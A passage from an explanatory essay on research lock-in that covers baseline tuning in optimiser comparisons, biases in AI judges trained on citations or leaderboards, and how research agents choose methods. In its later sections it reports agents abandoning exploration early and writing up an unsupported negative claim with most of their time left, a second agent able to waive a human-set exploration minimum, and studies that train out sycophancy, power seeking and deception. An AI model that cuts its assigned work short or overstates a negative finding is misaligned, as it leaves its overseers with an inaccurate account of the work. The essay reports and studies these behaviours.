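*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round in which each of 13 entries had to use one set of settings for nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but its settings made it almost identical to AdamW, so a well-tuned version of the old method beat nearly all the newer ones.

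Muon came sixth, but it would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier, because it narrowly missed several of them and near misses earn no credit. Software also affected the results. The top three entries all used PyTorch, and a JAX version of the winner reached the targets on a different set of tasks. The organisers attributed this to speed differences between the two frameworks, so fixing the chips and rules did not completely separate the optimisers' performance from that of their software.

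A fair comparison requires equal effort even in choosing default settings. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, used AlgoPerf tasks to test optimisers that are supposed to choose their own learning rate. The optimisers did badly with the settings recommended in their original papers. After a search for better defaults, the best of them improved a great deal but still came slightly behind an AdamW variant tuned through a similar search.

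### When older methods get a second chance

Computer-vision researchers have re-tested convolutional networks in this way. By 2021, transformers were beating older convolutional networks at recognising images, but their developers also used newer training recipes. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, with a recipe similar to those used for transformers. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the network. They then redesigned the network, borrowing some ideas from transformers, and reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a transformer of similar size.

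Much of the transformer's lead in vision had therefore come from better training and from design choices that a convolutional network could copy. For text, however, the LSTM fell further behind the transformer as computation increased. Convolutional networks were also unusually easy to re-test because they already had fast kernels and ran well on GPUs.

Engineers have found even larger effects from improving an old method's code. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, studied programs that decide where to place material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. Published timings implied that Optimize Any Topology, a machine-learning method, was 134 times as fast as conventional software.

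| Comparison | Speed of the machine-learning method relative to conventional software |
|---|---|
| Published timings | 134 times |
| Both original programs on the same computer | 78.6 times |
| Efficient GPU code for the same conventional method | 18.6 times |
| Conventional method stopped once its design was equally good | 3.47 times |

The last figure is somewhat generous to the conventional method, because Yang and Wang worked out afterwards when it could have stopped. A second machine-learning method had been up to 10.8 times as fast as the conventional program on their computer, but it was slower than their improved version of that program on all six test problems. Two of the six other methods they examined kept their advantage, so better baselines do not always remove a claimed gain.

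Yang and Wang also list earlier re-tests with similar results. One review found weak baselines in 60 of 76 articles on machine-learning methods for simulating fluids. Another team examined 18 neural methods for recommending products and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple rules often beat six of those seven.

In most of these cases, equal effort helped the older method. Authors have more reason to tune their own method than the one they hope to beat, so a single paper often favours the new method. Across a whole field, lock-in favours the leading method, because more people have worked on it. A paper on a new optimiser can contain both biases if its authors spend a month tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning AdamW, which has already benefited from years of other people's work.

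### Correcting for effort

Researchers could make such biases easier to detect by logging all their trials, including failures, along with the computing time and working hours spent. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some of the strongest entries in the company's open training contest came from careful tuning of existing components. Without a detailed record of the tuning, readers may attribute such a gain to a new idea in the same entry.

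Researchers can also use a log to draw a performance curve, which shows the best result to expect from each amount of tuning. Suppose three trials scored 70, 76 and 82. One trial chosen at random scores 76 on average. The best of two trials averages 80, because the three possible pairs have best scores of 76, 82 and 82. The best of all three is 82.

Akhtar and colleagues did this with their 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser. The table shows how far the best combination found would typically fall short of the best of all 23.

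| Combinations tried | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.66% | 7.52% |
| 5 | 1.69% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.09% |

In this study, Muon was the riskier choice for someone who could make only one attempt, but after ten attempts the difference was small. A single score for each optimiser would have hidden this. However, the curve does not show what a 24th combination would have achieved, and it depends on which values the researchers included.

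An equal number of trials can give one method a more thorough search than another. If a method has two settings with five possible values each, there are 25 combinations, and 23 trials cover nearly all of them. With four such settings there are 625 combinations, and 23 trials cover less than 4%. Experience with a method also helps. In AlgoPerf's division with tuning, all entrants got five trials, but people who entered a familiar optimiser already knew which values were likely to work.

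People tend to stop tuning a method when early trials go badly, so the longest logs come from methods that responded well. If statisticians relied on those logs to estimate how much tuning usually helps, and then adjusted older results, they would exaggerate what tuning could do for the other methods.

Random allocation would avoid this problem. A funder could take 40 little-tuned methods, pick 20 by lottery, and pay for 60 more trials of each. The difference in average improvement between the two groups would measure how much 60 more trials improve methods of this kind. It would not give the right correction for an individual method, since some respond to tuning much better than others.

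### What equal tuning leaves unequal

Tuning is the easiest kind of investment to equalise. Researchers can't give a neglected method several decades of chips, compilers and trained engineers to make a test fair. The design of the models can also favour the established method. Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that researchers often develop an optimiser and a model together, which makes it hard to judge either one separately.

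When one method has poor software, the winner can depend on whether equal tuning means equal trials or equal time. In the invented example, B won by 86 to 82 when both methods had 63 trials. Now suppose B has no fast kernel and each of its trials takes eight times as long, about the slowdown that Barham and Isard found when a compiler had to generate convolution code from scratch. In the time A takes to run 63 trials, B can complete only seven, so it scores 80 and loses to A's 82.

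Comparing the methods after equal hours shows which is better for someone who has to use today's tools. A comparison after equal trials comes closer to showing which method is worth building better tools for, though it may still underrate B if slow code forces its developers to use a smaller model or less data.

After equal tuning, a win for a neglected method is therefore more informative than a loss. Winning despite worse tools is strong evidence of merit, but if the method loses, the idea may be inferior or the tools may have held it back. To tell these apart, a funder could pay for a fast kernel, repeat the comparison, and see how much of the gap remains.

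## AI judges trained on research outcomes

An AI judge is a model trained to predict which of two research ideas or papers will do better. Its developers collect finished comparisons, hide the results and reward the model for predicting them correctly. Researchers rarely put equal effort into both methods in those comparisons, so a judge can become accurate partly by learning which kinds of method people have already worked on most.

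### Asking every question twice

Language models often favour whichever option they read first. To correct for this, developers usually ask about each pair in both orders and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the better idea both times. A model that guesses independently each time scores 25% on average. One that always picks the idea listed first scores zero, and one that picks an idea at random but keeps the same choice in both orders averages 50%.

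This scoring can make training look more impressive than it is. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% afterwards. The untrained model chose the same idea regardless of which came first in only 29% of pairs, but it was correct on about 69% of those. The trained model was consistent on 94% of pairs and correct on about 82% of those. Most of the 57-point rise therefore came from more consistent answers, although the untrained model may have been consistent mainly on the easier pairs.

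### Pairs from a single paper

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took their pairs of ideas from conference papers on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. (Jiaxin Wen, the lead author here, is not the Wen of the optimiser re-tests.) Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, because results from different papers may depend on different settings. An idea counted as better if it won on more of the paper's benchmarks, and the researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A language model then described each idea without its results. For a rival method, the model worked from the paper that had introduced it, because papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfavourably.

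The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, or trained it further, on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it a search tool that finds and summarises older papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model could not have read that comparison. The fine-tuned judge scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning scored about 52%.

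Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 language-processing researchers and tested them on 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five researchers voted on each pair. The majority was right about 22 pairs (48.9%), and the judge was right about 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best-performing researcher on each topic after seeing the results raised the human score to 60%. The sample is small, but the results suggest experts find this task very hard.

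The strictest test used ideas that nobody had published. In an earlier study, researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 new ideas, about half proposed by an AI system. The judge compared the ideas with their baselines and got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak.

Taking both ideas from one paper removes some unfair comparisons, since the same people usually chose the data and scoring rules for both. Student checkers also corrected or removed pairs in which one idea had an unfair set-up. But a results table rarely shows how long the authors tuned each method. In the invented tuning example, method A beat method B only because it had more trials, and a judge trained on that result would learn to choose A.

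This bias can weaken lock-in as well as reinforce it. Authors tend to take more care with their own new method, so a judge trained on single papers may overrate new ideas. It may also overrate ideas that resemble the leading direction, because authors can tune such ideas more easily with existing code. The accuracy figures don't separate these two effects.

### Pairs from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas from 724 leaderboards on Papers With Code. The developers rescaled the results on each leaderboard to make gaps between entries comparable, and kept pairs whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations. They set aside 869 pairs for testing. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 77.1%, while GPT-5, a much larger model with no special training, scored 61.1%. Qwen3-8B scored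 71% on pairs with a gap of one standard deviation and about 85% on pairs with larger gaps.

Nearly all the training pairs came from language tasks, and the judge's advantage over GPT-5 did not carry over to other subjects. On 705 pairs from leaderboards for subjects such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the judge scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A version trained to write out its reasoning scored 49.1%. It also scored 67.5% on pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, so some of what it learned applies more widely.

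Two entries on a leaderboard may come from different papers and years, and their developers may have had very different budgets. The descriptions leave out names, dates and results, but a reader who knows the field can often guess how old a method is. The table divides the test pairs by which idea won and compares the judge with the simple rule of choosing the newer idea, or tossing a coin if both are from the same year.

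| Pairs in which | Share of test | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer idea won | 55% | 84.9% | 100% |
| The older idea won | 21% | 69.7% | 0% |
| Both ideas were from the same year | 23% | 65.4% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100% | 77.1% | 67% |

The rule would have beaten GPT-5 without using the descriptions of the ideas. The judge clearly does more than apply the rule, since it was right about most of the pairs in which the older idea won. But it was 15 points less accurate on those pairs than on pairs in which the newer idea won. One of the versions trained to explain their answers sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

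The developers defend the judge's preference for newer methods as "a learnable empirical prior about scientific progress", because newer methods usually do score higher. They are right if the goal is to forecast a leaderboard. But newer methods have also had faster chips, better software and larger pretrained models to build on, so a judge that favors them cannot separate a method's merit from the investment behind it.

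The test also involves less forecasting than its name suggests. The developers randomly split each period's ideas between training and testing, so the judge was trained on other ideas from the same years as those it was tested on. On only 52 pairs from 2025, all outside language processing, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.

### Citations as the label

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on citations instead of scores. The 720,341 training pairs came from a pool of 2.1 million preprints, and 83% were from physics. In each pair, the more-cited preprint had at least eight more citations than the other, which had at most 70% as many. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning and received a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited preprint.

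The largest of the newer models they trained, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training, a difference of 11 pairs, and did better in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%. Large general models have apparently learned a good deal from ordinary training about which papers become popular. The trained judge learned more than a list of famous papers, since it also scored 83.1% on pairs from 2025, which were later than its training papers, and 88.5% when the labels came from reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference.

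In one published example, the judge compared a new algorithm for training language models with a new way of generating training examples. It chose the algorithm, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay in use while ways of making data change quickly, and it also considered "citation momentum". This reasoning is a sensible way to predict citations, but it does not show whether the algorithm would beat a rival that had received as much attention.

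Even when papers are matched by field, some belong to more crowded research directions than others, and this alone can produce a large difference in citations. Suppose two papers are equally good, but one belongs to a direction with 1,000 new papers a year and the other to a direction with 50. If each new paper has a 2% chance of citing the one in its direction, the first gets about 20 citations a year and the second gets about one. This pair would easily meet the thresholds for the training data and would train the judge to rate the first paper as better.

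Some developers count resources as part of research quality. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can estimate a "taste" score for 300 papers in six disciplines. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and the prestige of the journal another 15.3%. A further 10.1% depends on how many authors a paper has and how many countries they come from. A paper that rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile on this last measure gains six points out of 100 with no change in the research.

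Gao and colleagues calculated these weights from how well each feature predicted citations and journal prestige. The score includes team size because it was related more strongly to prestige, though it had little connection with citations. A model that matched the benchmark perfectly would rate work by large international teams more highly because prestigious journals favor it.

Citations may become less informative if researchers let AI systems choose their references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a set of real papers and limited how many they could cite. Models from different companies favoured the same papers, while experts choosing from the same sets did not. Using several models together removed less than half of this extra concentration of citations. The experiment did not track whether any of the citations reached published work. If they do, later judges will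 train on labels that earlier models helped to create.

### Training a second model to please the judge

Tong and colleagues used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of their judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes new research. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins. Training then makes the model more likely to propose ideas like those that won most often.

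A judge's slight preference for popular methods affects every round of this training. Suppose the eight ideas are equally good, but two use a popular method and the judge picks a popular idea over an unpopular one 60% of the time. The popular ideas then win 59% of their comparisons on average, and the unpopular ones win 47%. This pushes the model slightly towards the popular method, and training repeats the push many times across 4,000 papers. The starting papers push in the same direction, because all of them already had many citations.

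The researchers asked three large models which of two ideas would receive more citations and took the majority answer. The trained 30-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. But a model trained with an ordinary language model as the judge, one with no citation training, reached 73.0%. The three evaluating models answered the same question that the judge had used to assign rewards, so their agreement shows that the model learned to write ideas that sound likely to attract citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

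### What the checks leave in place

The developers of all three judges checked whether their judge relied on shortcuts. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which did not mislead the judge. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might give away the winner, such as more complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. The judge's accuracy averaged 81.3% when such a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser.

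Tong and colleagues tested their judge on 541 pairs of papers that shared a professor as an author and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They also tested it on 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Citation training improved both main models by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs.

| Check | What it deals with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both ideas from one paper (Wen and colleagues) | Many differences in data and scoring | Unequal tuning, and years of earlier work on one method |
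| Famous laboratory names (Wen and colleagues) | Reliance on a name in the text | The effect of a laboratory's money on its results |
| Length and age of the ideas (both of the judges trained on scores) | Reliance on presentation or date | Better tools for one of the methods |
| Same professor, subfield and quarter (Tong and colleagues) | Much of the difference in reputation and funding | Different tools and audiences for the two methods |
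| Similar topic (Tong and colleagues) | Broad differences in subject | Different tools for two methods on one topic |

Most of these checks concern clues in the text. The effect of investment is harder to remove because it changes the results that the judge learns to predict. For example, a model that uses standard attention may have scored well because FlashAttention, a fast kernel, let its developers train it for longer. The judge can then learn that methods with attention win, even if their descriptions never mention FlashAttention.

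Comparing papers by the same professor comes closest to holding investment fixed, since both projects probably had access to similar money and equipment. But one paper might still use a standard transformer and the other an operation with no fast kernel. The check also applies only to the test pairs, and the judge had already learned from hundreds of thousands of pairs that were not matched this way.

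No check in the table covers how well a method suits the available chips. Developers could test whether a judge uses this as a clue by adapting the stress tests to record how much of each method's arithmetic can run on tensor cores and whether the method has a fast kernel. If the judge were right 85% of the time when the better-supported method won but 60% when that method lost, the judge would probably be relying on hardware fit. This test would need no new experiments, but it could not show whether the better-supported method deserved to win.

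### The case for predicting under present tools

A laboratory with a month of computing time has to use the software and chips it already has, so a method that would outperform the alternatives only after two years of work on kernels is the wrong choice. An AI judge that ignored past investment in software and chips would give that laboratory worse advice.

The newest general models are already useful for such decisions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted each result from the task, the existing code and the proposed change. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted correctly 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in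 outcomes. Bansal and colleagues estimate that testing only the idea it ranked highest from a long list would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea on the list.

Accuracy varied widely between models and between tasks, however. The weakest of the five models predicted the right direction 69% of the time. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation for detecting abusive comments but only 39% for identifying dog breeds. All five models also underestimated how much the larger changes would matter. A laboratory that relied on the predicted effect sizes might reject an unusual idea with a large possible benefit because the forecast made the benefit look modest.

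*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which two models tried to pick the better of two finished solutions to the same task. The more accurate model was right on 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons, while a rule that favoured the more complex solution was right on 50.8%. The two tests are too different for a comparison of their results to measure progress, but in both, models showed predictive skill without special training.

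Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, come closer to testing whether a judge can allow for changed conditions. They collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research set-ups, including several for training small language models. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 predicted which changes would help in a set-up from which it had no records. They scored its predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one unrelated to the true order. Giving the model 244 records from four other set-ups raised its average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

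Simple copying from the records did much worse. For a variant of the optimiser Muon, a program that looks up the most similar earlier experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018, because most such changes had helped elsewhere. The variant actually made the result worse by 0.036, because the new set-up already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted a decline of 0.035 from a description of the set-up, without any records. A language model can therefore recognise at least some cases where the record would mislead someone who did not check what the earlier experiments had in common.

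Wang and colleagues varied the starting point, the data and the model, but not the years of work behind each method. All the records come from current chips and software, so they cannot show whether the model would recognise a method that loses only because nobody has written a kernel for it.

### Where a good forecast points the wrong way

Average accuracy hides the cases that matter most for lock-in. Suppose 10% of pairs would change order if both methods had equal effort, and a judge agrees with the published result on 77% of pairs of either kind. It would choose the method with more merit on at most

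0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.23 ≈ 0.72

of all pairs, which is a small loss. But on the pairs that change order, it would be right at most 23% of the time, far less often than someone who tossed a coin. A judge can therefore be a good guide to merit in general and a bad one for neglected methods.

An unusual idea that a judge dislikes may be weak, so the dislike alone is no reason to give the idea the benefit of the doubt. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals written by AI agents with human-written papers published in 2026. Reviewers who did not know the source rated each one's likelihood of success from 0 to 100. The human papers averaged about 71, proposals that resembled a human paper averaged 54, and proposals that resembled none averaged 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals in the last group were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

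That is probably true of most of them. But the reviewers were also predicting success, presumably with today's tools in mind, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. If the 2026 papers had come from a locked-in field, its reviewers might have given similar ratings.

### A test with reversed rankings

A direct test of whether a judge has learned to recognize merit would use pairs of methods whose ranking changed when their tuning, software or hardware changed. The judge would predict which method wins under two sets of conditions. In the first, the methods have the tuning, software and chips behind the published result. In the second, both have had equal tuning, or the less supported method has received a fast kernel or a suitable chip. Experiments would then check the predictions.

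Half of the items should be pairs whose ranking did not change. Otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by always predicting a reversal. An answer would count only if the judge was right under both sets of conditions and in both orders, so independent guessing would score 1/16, or about 6%. These are the results to expect from three kinds of judge that make no other mistakes:

| What the judge does | Reversed pairs | Unchanged pairs | All pairs |
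|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the published ranking | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always predicts a reversal | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recognises which rankings depend on investment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The optimiser re-tests and the work on structural design both supply items in which the ranking reversed. For language, the transformer kept its lead over the LSTM in a partly equalised comparison, so that pair could provisionally serve as an item in which the ranking did not change. However, the descriptions must keep the ideas fixed. The convolutional network that caught up with transformers in vision had borrowed some of their design, so it was not quite the same method that had lost.

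Another weakness of published re-tests is that a judge may have read them in training. People also tend to publish a re-test when the result surprises them, so published re-tests are a poor guide to how often rankings reverse. Drawing pairs at random from the judges' own test sets and repeating the experiments with equal tuning would be better. If 15% of rankings reversed, finding 50 reversals would take about 330 pairs. The judge's accuracy on those 50 would then have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

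AI agents could do much of this work on small models. In a separate check of 66 ideas, Bansal and colleagues had two models each write code for every idea, and 58 gave nearly the same result with either version. Agents could also create new hardware reversals by writing a kernel for the less supported method and timing both again. People would still need to define equal effort, and small-scale results may not hold for large models.

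Citation judges need a different version, because tuning can't change how many citations a paper already has. Researchers could use events that made some work easier to build on without changing its quality. The agreements with DuPont, for example, raised citations to existing articles on the affected mice. In some pairs of articles, the less cited one may have become the more cited one for reasons unrelated to merit. A judge trained on such a pair before the switch would have learned the opposite preference from one trained after it.

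None of the three judges' developers ran this kind of test. A judge could fail it and still help a laboratory choose next month's experiments, but it would be a poor reward for a model that proposes new directions. One that passed could search the record for methods that lost while they had little support and suggest which to test again, which would be more useful than ranking popular ideas.

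## What research agents choose, and whether their choices deepen lock-in

People can ignore an AI judge's advice, but a research agent acts on its own preferences. If agents prefer methods that already have good tools, their work will extend those methods' lead. Several recent studies recorded what agents chose when they had days or weeks to work.

### Ten weeks with one agent

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) asked an agent to improve an image-recognition network. Attention in this vision transformer could relate only channels, the network's separate maps of features such as edges, whereas attention in most others relates different parts of an image. Over about ten weeks, the agent tried around 100 changes, one at a time, using 2,400 GPU hours. It kept a change if accuracy rose and otherwise returned to the previous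 version.

| Image test | Accuracy at the start | Best accuracy | Ideas that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.67% | 96.59% | 36–38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.34% | 83.37% | 32% |
| ImageNet | 77.65% | 77.91% | 12% |

The agent's first change produced about four-fifths of the gain on CIFAR-10. This change added a feedforward layer, a standard part of transformers that most of the starting network lacked. The small gain on ImageNet came with 20% more parameters.

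Without prompting, the agent never proposed several of the directions listed in its brief, including state-space and linear-attention ways of mixing channels. It preferred ideas close to whatever had worked last. Before the ImageNet stage, the researchers gave it a menu of five directions and told it to be bolder. It then tried sparse attention, which lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, and linear attention, which lowered it by 14.72 points. The larger drop could have come from a coding error or unsuitable settings, but the agent tried linear attention only once. The published list of experiments includes no state-space version.

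Both ImageNet improvements used low-rank attention, which compresses the table of attention scores and was also among the options given to the agent. The agent's next five ideas were variations on it, and all five failed. Its notes from this period included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another variation.

Safdar and Saadeldin think the workflow caused most of this caution. An agent that keeps only one current version and reverses every change that lowers accuracy cannot return to an earlier design or combine two changes that help only together. Their main evidence is that the share of ideas involving new code rose from 5% to 76% once the agent could edit code freely and search the literature. But the rules about what it should propose changed at the same time, and the share of ideas that helped hardly changed.

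They attribute two other habits to the agent itself. It retreated to small changes after a bold idea failed, even when the rules allowed another bold attempt, and it relied on a small set of well-known papers. Nobody ran the same agent under a different workflow, so they had to judge, rather than measure, which habits came from the workflow and which from the agent's inherent bias.

The run also shows how a decision can persist after the conditions that justified it have changed. On CIFAR-10, the agent gained 0.68 points by switching off two techniques that blend training images. On CIFAR-100, after the researchers told it to re-tune for the larger problem, it gained 0.77 points by bringing back a mild form of one of them.

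### Settling too early

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had one score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on broader questions from two unpublished conference papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data has drifted from the kind of data a model is built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

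The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring, but when the first of its three methods gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent used small tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. It had about 110 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues had set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, but a second AI agent could waive it.

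In bandit-problem terms, the first agent stopped at the first arm that gave a reward, while the second dropped arms before it could tell which were bad and which were only slow to give rewards. The agents could easily have restarted, so this is not lock-in. But if agents behaved this way across a whole field, they would favour methods that work at the first attempt, which tend to be those with mature tools.

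GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the data-drift project, failed somewhat differently. It spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and ran out of money in just over two days, before it could test its best candidate properly. The sample is small, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result instead of starting again.

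### Why agents choose the same methods

Agents working separately often arrive at the same idea. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents tried to improve on methods from published papers without seeing the papers' solutions. One problem was to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. More than 20 runs used the same basic method, which combined a small set of extra parameters with a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The instructions left the choice of method open, but agents often followed the approach in the example code they had received.

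That is the most direct sign in these studies that existing software influences an agent's choices, although nobody varied the software. Researchers could test this by giving half the agents example code for one method and the other half equally good code for a rival. They could also artificially slow one method and see whether agents abandon it.

Agents may also choose the same method because it is good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature.

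On two other behaviours, the agents did change course, moving to training on pairs once it scored better. Runs with a wider range of ideas did not score higher. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea used the same basic mechanism. The record of past research may narrow an agent's choices and still improve its results. In a single test on sycophancy, agents with the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20.7% for agents without it.

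Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested whether AI agents narrow the range of research ideas in 12 fields. Their agents generated 219,655 ideas, each from five starting papers. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did. About 90% contained a method missing from the five papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. The agents' instructions already required novelty, so asking for it was not enough. Some of the difference may come from AI-written descriptions sounding alike. Four of the five models were also fairly small.

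These ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that became most common in each field the following year, compared with 36.5% for human follow-up papers. The agents seem to have stayed closer to their starting papers than to the leading direction. If so, an agent that starts from papers on a neglected direction might stay just as close to that direction.

### Unconventional methods that held up

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent twice tested splitting attention into several heads, as most transformers do. Accuracy fell both times, so the agent kept a single head. They say an earlier channel-attention design also used a single head, but the result shows that an agent can follow its own measurements even when they go against common practice.

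Chen and colleagues' agents produced more substantial successes. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. The methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison favoured the agents, which could revise their methods over about 150 scored attempts, while the people had one attempt. Most of the methods were conventional too. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that a language model rated as novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in a separate behavioural audit, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

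A good result on small models may also fail to carry over to production models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weak supervision, compared with 23% for human researchers. But according to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the work, the method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

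### How one choice affects the next

The studies followed agents within single projects, whereas lock-in builds up over many. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that

payoff = merit × √investment

Direction A has a merit of 1.0 and has received three units of investment. Direction B has a merit of 1.3 but has received only one unit. The table shows their payoffs after an agent puts all its new units into one of them.

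| New units | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.91 |

An agent that follows the record sees a payoff of 1.73 for A and 1.30 for B, so it puts four units into A and gets 2.65. An agent that corrects for investment divides each payoff by the square root of past investment, finds that B has more merit, puts its four units there and gets 2.91. With only one unit to spend, however, A is the better choice, and B overtakes it only at about 1.9 units.

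The agent that chose A also made B harder to choose next time. A has now received seven units, and B would need about 7.7 new units to beat the same spending on A. Each unit spent on A raises this threshold by about 1.45. An agent with four units that corrects perfectly for past investment would now be right to pick A, because the earlier agent did not correct for it. If developers train the next agent on these results, its training data will also show a larger gap between A and B than the first agent's did.

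The correction can go wrong if the agent misjudges how much investment B has had. Suppose B can use some of A's software, so it has really had two units. Its merit is then 1.30/√2, or 0.92, and four more units would bring B only to 2.25.

The agent could spend one unit on B to find out. B's payoff would rise to 1.84 if it had received one unit before, but only to 1.59 if it had received two. In the first case, the agent continues with B and reaches 2.91. In the second, it puts the remaining three units into A and reaches 2.45, which is 0.20 less than without the test. The test is worth running if the agent thinks there is at least a 43% chance that B is the better direction. Real experiments are noisier than this, so telling the two cases apart would usually take more than one unit.

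### Can AI escape the science it learned from?

Mabrok calls a more general version of this problem the bootstrap paradox. If today's science is stuck in a local optimum, as he argues, then nearly everything an AI system reads comes from inside it. The system learns to produce ideas similar to those it has read, so it has little chance of finding something better. He gives five reasons why AI might escape anyway.

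The written record includes ideas that researchers did not pursue, and AI could match these with current problems. Mabrok's best example of such a match came from a person, Haithem Taha, who used a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics to build a new theory of how wings produce lift. The standard theory assumes a single sharp trailing edge, while Taha's also covers other shapes. He spent years studying the history of mechanics without publishing anything from it. An AI system could search for such matches much faster, but somebody would still have to develop each one, because the record may contain an old idea without the tools to make it competitive.

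Mabrok also suggests that AI could look for patterns in unsolved problems and anomalies, which may show where current frameworks break down. This would be harder in fields where researchers rarely publish their failures.

Another of his reasons is that AI can manipulate formal structures without the habits of thought that limit human mathematicians. Tang and Yang's results fit this loosely, since AI ideas were less varied than human papers in all of their 12 fields except mathematics. But even in mathematics, the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did.

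He also proposes using AI to simulate alternative histories of science, for example by developing physics from Leibniz's idea that space is only a set of relations between objects. But the AI's training data includes how physics turned out, which may pull the alternative towards familiar results. His remaining reason is that AI has no career to protect.

Mabrok warns that AI could instead amplify lock-in by speeding up work within current frameworks, which in the model amounts to adding units to A. He says most AI work in science is of this kind, but he does not count it. Easier engineering could also weaken lock-in. If AI-written code lets a laboratory do four units of work with the effort one used to take, B becomes the better choice for a laboratory that could previously manage only one unit, provided it corrects for past investment.

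### Does it help to have no career?

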